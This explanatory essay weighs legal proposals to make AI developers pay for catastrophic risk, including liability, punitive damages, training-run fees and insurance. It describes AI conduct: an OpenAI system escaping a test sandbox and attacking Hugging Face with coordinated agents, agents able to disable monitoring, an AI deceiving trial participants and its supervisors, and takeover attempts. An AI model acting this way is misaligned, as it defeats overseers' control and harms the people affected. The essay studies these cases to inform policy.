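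Soares's support for a ban also departs less from his principle than it seems to. Even libertarians who want a very small state usually accept a police force to deal with thieves. If imposing the risk of extinction is theft, and no affordable payment would be enough, the same police would be justified in stopping it. The argument with Rothbard's followers is over whether imposing that risk is theft.

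Soares's later public case depends less on what developers owe. In October 2025, he told Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like modern methods, "would be a death sentence". He argued that companies grow their systems instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what the systems will pursue. For example, he said that when ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI told it to stop, and this largely failed. His argument requires no view about property or payment. It is compatible with the insurance argument but makes it largely unnecessary, since hardly anyone would sell their consent to near-certain death.

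### Liability instead of new rules in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and suggested that the US government help coordinate the slowdown and make safety standards binding. Members and allies of the Trump administration replied that the companies should slow down on their own and answer in court for any harm they cause.

David Sacks was Trump's AI czar until March and now leads the president's panel of outside science advisers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he wrote that the easiest way for Anthropic and OpenAI not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them form a cartel, and for an approval process that would supersede product liability. His worry about the approval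 process is understandable, since a company might use official approval as a defence when someone sued. But the companies also had a reason to ask for the waiver, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product is the kind of agreement antitrust authorities investigate.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the same position before a House committee on 15 September, arguing that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). On CNBC six days later, he imagined AI companies, or one of their employees, announcing "a 10% chance of an extinction-level event" and then asking the government to assume their liability. He said the administration would refuse, and that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to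 destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, points out that the industry will probably have only a few winners, which puts a company that slows down alone at a disadvantage.

The best case for relying on liability is that it avoids the problem of discretion, since no official has to forecast what a new machine might do. It also gives a company that knows its own product a reason to make it safe. Senator Josh Hawley gave another reason at a 2023 hearing. He said that companies usually capture the agencies meant to regulate them, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, offers an example from cars. BMW and Mercedes had German approval for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but both paused the rollout in 2026. Kessler believes they did so because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash. The companies cited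 costs, so this is weak evidence, but it illustrates how the prospect of a lawsuit could change behaviour before anyone is hurt.

Josh Marshall, no admirer of Sacks, agreed that liability was a key issue. In *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, published in Talking Points Memo, he described the past quarter-century of Big Tech as a story of externalities nobody had properly accounted for. Soares makes the same complaint about AI.

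The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale on 17 September in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026). He agreed that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but saw no reason for liability to replace regulation. Aviation has both, and he argued that commercial flying would not be safe without rules at several levels, starting with design. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, drugs and financial services also have government standards, checks and incident investigations alongside liability. Marcus had given Hawley a similar answer in 2023, warning that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that it was often unclear which laws applied to AI. By 2026, Hawley supported both liability and regulation.

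The law was still unclear in October. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents for deciding how careful a developer must be, or whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI agent does damage. Legal experts doubted that existing product liability and cybersecurity laws were strong enough. The administration relied on more than lawsuits. On 9 October, its new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and threatened unspecified consequences if they did not. Bessent also said that the US would propose a system for it and China to warn each other of AI incidents, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026).

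Soares and Bessent agree that developers should bear the cost of the dangers they create. They differ on when to collect it, but the timing hardly matters for a limited accident. Suppose a wealthy company has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Soares would charge it $100 million a year in advance. A court applying strict liability would charge it $10 billion if the accident happened, which also averages $100 million a year. The company has the same reason to be careful either way. But nobody could sue after extinction, so the average court charge for that risk is zero, however high the risk is. A liability shield against Bessent's 10% event would therefore be worthless to the companies, and refusing them one would not make them more careful about it.

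City Zero, a pseudonymous Substack writer, came close to this point on 6 October, observing that the law of compensation assumes a victim who can receive money and a defendant who has enough of it, and that a large enough catastrophe could remove both. City Zero did not mention Soares and wanted measures to prevent a catastrophe, not payment in advance. Later that month, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Victims who survived such an incident might win in court and still go largely unpaid.

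## Legal proposals to make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk

Nobody could sue after an extinction, so Robin Hanson and the law professor Gabriel Weil would rely on lawsuits over near misses, meaning limited harms that could easily have become catastrophes. Developers would have to pay for the larger danger as well as the harm done. Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, would charge developers before anything goes wrong, as Soares wants.

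### Hanson's formula

Hanson's 2023 plan addresses "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself too fast for anyone to respond. He worries about this less than many people do, and wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. In *Foom Liability*, he points out that a long series of things must go wrong first. The AI has to find a huge, secret improvement, its values have to change, and its owners have to notice nothing until they can no longer stop it. For each such case, there should be many in which the AI is caught hiding its plans, or escapes but is too weak to do much harm. A developer who could have to pay a lot for those lesser cases has a reason to prevent the catastrophic ones too.

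Hanson would apply strict liability, as courts already do to dynamite and pet tigers, because nobody knows how much care is enough. Developers would have to carry insurance, since they might otherwise be judgment-proof. They would also owe punitive damages, according to the formula

D = (M + H) × F^N.

D is the total the developer owes, and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed sum greater than zero, and F, a multiplier greater than one. N is how many of eight conditions helped cause the harm. Seven concern the AI: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that the owner monitored it negligently.

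Suppose an AI does $10 million of damage, M is $1 million and F is 2. If no condition applies, the developer owes $11 million. Each condition that applies doubles the amount, to $176 million with four and $2.8 billion with all eight. Because of M, a developer whose AI behaves alarmingly but does hardly any damage would still owe about $256 million if all eight conditions applied.

Hanson left the probability of extinction out of the formula because he did not want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of it. He hoped that people could agree on the formula and then argue only about M and F. They could still disagree widely, since with all eight conditions the $2.8 billion bill falls to $282 million if F is 1.5 and rises to $72 billion if F is 3. In 2024, Hanson added that much of the money should go to a broader group than the victims. Otherwise, someone who lost $10 million could profit from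 the accident by collecting $2.8 billion.

Yudkowsky wrote that he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced the plan worldwide. The blogger Peter McCluskey wanted the most ambitious AI companies to carry insurance for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He imagined an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, but people shut it down before it clearly harms anyone. He thought the right penalty for this would be about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. With the values above, Hanson's formula would give at most $256 million. McCluskey guessed that compulsory insurance had only a 5% chance of bringing an important safety benefit, but considered even that a great bargain.

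### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, distinguishes harms that a developer or its insurer could pay for from uninsurable risks, whose losses would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Ordinary damages can deal with the insurable harms. He would let courts address the uninsurable risks by adding punitive damages when an accident reveals that the developer was also risking something much worse.

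In his example, a company uses an AI to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The AI cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that using this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

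American courts would not make such an award today. They normally grant punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let those damages far exceed the victim's loss. The punitive damages here are 200 times the loss. Weil thinks judges could change the rules but probably won't, and he would prefer legislation.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told the podcaster Filan that Hanson's formula seemed fairly arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions equal weight, and many of them are matters of degree; for example, an AI can be partly self-improving. Weil's own method is based directly on the size of the risk, which is harder to estimate. He replied that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury makes it after seeing how a particular system failed, while a regulator has to make it beforehand.

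A company that fears these awards might get rid of small, visible accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil shares this worry, so he would make the award depend on whether the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If a cheap fix would have protected the trial's participants but done nothing about that risk, the jury would add little. The rule is sensible, but jurors would have to settle a question on which AI researchers may disagree.

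Filan raised the harder problem that a very capable AI might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, leaving no near miss to sue over. Weil answered that even a capable AI might attempt a takeover and fail. He said it might act too early because it expects its developers to retrain it, or have a goal so narrow that it doesn't mind getting caught. He added that the law could work without actual near misses, as long as companies expected them. But he conceded that if developers can be confident that near misses are unlikely, liability will not deter them enough and governments will need other policies.

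Each award has to be larger when near misses are rarer. Suppose the AI in the clinical trial had only a one in ten chance of causing an accident that led to a lawsuit. A company facing a $2 billion award would then expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs everyone else $2 billion. To close the gap, the award would have to be $20 billion, or $200 billion if the chance were one in a hundred. At $10 million per life, even a one in a million chance of human extinction has an expected cost of $82 billion.

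### Trout's fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four criticisms of Weil's plan. The plan would use punitive damages in an unprecedented way that might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reliably indicate an uninsurable risk may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the connection between accident and risk case by case, with erratic results, and would miss much of the available information. Finally, the threat of punitive damages is so vague a signal that developers may see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. Legislation could ease the first problem, though constitutional limits would remain. The fourth problem is more serious, because the plan works only if companies respond by becoming safer.

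Trout proposes a compulsory government programme instead. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely those disasters are.

The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. Suppose it asks whether a training run of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a particular disaster. Each expert answers and predicts how the others will answer. If the experts predict on average that 20% will say yes, and 30% do, then "yes" is more common than predicted and earns a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is. They should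 therefore expect their honest answer to earn the bonus, provided that most others are honest too.

Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests making independent experts the great majority of respondents and ignoring a company's own answers when calculating its fee. The survey does not depend on checking answers against an actual extinction, which avoids the main problem with betting on one. But it rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if most experts share the same mistake, the fee will be wrong too.

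Trout recommends spending the money on public purposes related to AI, including safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add money when several developers backed the same project. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. This encourages developers to fund research that helps all of them.

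| Proposal | When the developer pays | What sets the amount | Who receives it | Does it reach extinction risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Before any harm | People's asking prices or an assessed charge | Everyone at risk | Yes |
| *Foom Liability* | After an accident | The harm, multiplied for each condition | The victims and a wider group | Only through near misses |
| Weil | After an accident | The harm plus the expected cost of the catastrophe risked | The people who sue | Only through near misses |
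| Trout | For each training run | An expert survey and an official estimate of the damage | Safety research and other public programmes | Yes |

Trout's plan comes closest to Soares's because the developer pays in advance, and pays more for a more dangerous project. Trout says the programme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. But nobody would ask the people at risk for their consent or pay them. If imposing the risk is theft, as Soares says, it would still be theft when the developer pays into a fund for safety research. The public might still gain more from successful safety research than from a small payment. As with Soares's assessed charge, a fee that counted the full cost of extinction could be high enough to act as a ban.

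### What private insurers can cover

Hanson's and Weil's plans depend partly on private insurance. Weil would require more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a system unless it persuaded an insurer that the system was safe or raised enough capital of its own. The insurer would be a useful check on an overconfident company, though its premiums would reflect only the claims it might still exist to pay.

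Those claims could soon exceed what insurers can afford. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at no more than $20 billion, even if it combines several policies. That is just enough for the lower end of McCluskey's range, but not the upper end. The $20 billion award in the clinical trial example would use up all the cover a company could buy. Existing policies also almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

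Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose contributors include insurers, Weil, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain the private insurance market without exceeding its capacity, and consider most larger catastrophes practically uninsurable without government help. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one fault could cause thousands of claims at once. They add that insuring against smaller, related risks may also help control the risk of extinction.

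The larger losses could be shared as they are for nuclear accidents. In the United States, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backstops the rest. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes that remain insurable, with strict liability up to a cap. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that it would only make them do less. Weil rejects the nuclear model because it shifts the largest losses to the public. He thinks this suits a policy meant to compensate victims, but not one meant to prevent disasters that nobody yet knows how to rule out.

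In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. People injured by AI products often already have health insurance. If the developer's insurer covers the same injury, customers pay twice, once through their own premiums and again through the price of the product. Even if strict liability made products safer, the extra insurance could cost more than the added safety is worth. This is a good argument about ordinary injuries, but it is weaker for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and health insurers would not pay Weil's punitive damages.

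### New laws and bills in 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for lawmakers in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable if an event, or a series of events within a year, killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or destroyed $1 billion of property. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted on its own. Companies that release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The special liability would apply only once the harm was catastrophic, so it would not cover a near miss that hurt nobody.

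Two proposals in Congress address smaller incidents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Both proposals fit Bessent and Sacks's demand that companies answer for harm in court.

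The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, but an injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when the technology makes proof too difficult. Only individuals can claim, and only for actual losses, such as injury or damage to private property. The directive therefore helps victims of ordinary accidents but does not charge developers for near-catastrophes.

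### The Hugging Face break-in as a near miss

In July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

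The incident supports Weil's expectation that dangerous systems will sometimes fail visibly before they can cause their worst harm. The amount OpenAI should pay is less clear. At least three of Hanson's conditions seem to apply, since the system acted as an agent, could do many kinds of task and used stolen credentials. Lawyers could argue over whether it deceived people intentionally, whether escaping counts as fighting its owners for control, and whether OpenAI monitored it negligently. If the damage were $10 million, with the same M and F as before, OpenAI would owe $88 million if three conditions applied and $704 million if six did.

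Weil's method would leave even more to argue about. OpenAI's experts could tell a jury that the agents wanted a good score, not power. Opposing experts could reply that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated an attack. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, a 0.01% chance would justify $100 million in punitive damages, and a 1% chance $10 billion. The jury would also have to consider what might have prevented the break-in. Stronger isolation would also help contain a more dangerous system, but it would not change what the agents were willing to do.

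California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different approach when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that the danger to the public makes it a "public nuisance" under state law. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI answered that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

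Bonta's claim is based partly on harm that has not happened yet, which brings it closer to Soares's view that imposing a serious risk is already a wrong. But a project's profit has no fixed relation to its danger. A company that earned nothing from a reckless experiment would have no profit to give up, though a court could still order it to stop.

The lawsuit also gives companies a reason not to disclose safety problems. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosures, including its report that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring. If such a report could add billions of dollars to an award, a company might stop looking for near misses or hide the ones it found. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and court rules that do not encourage companies to hide evidence. Hanson's and Weil's plans would need similar rules, because people cannot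 sue over near misses they do not know about.
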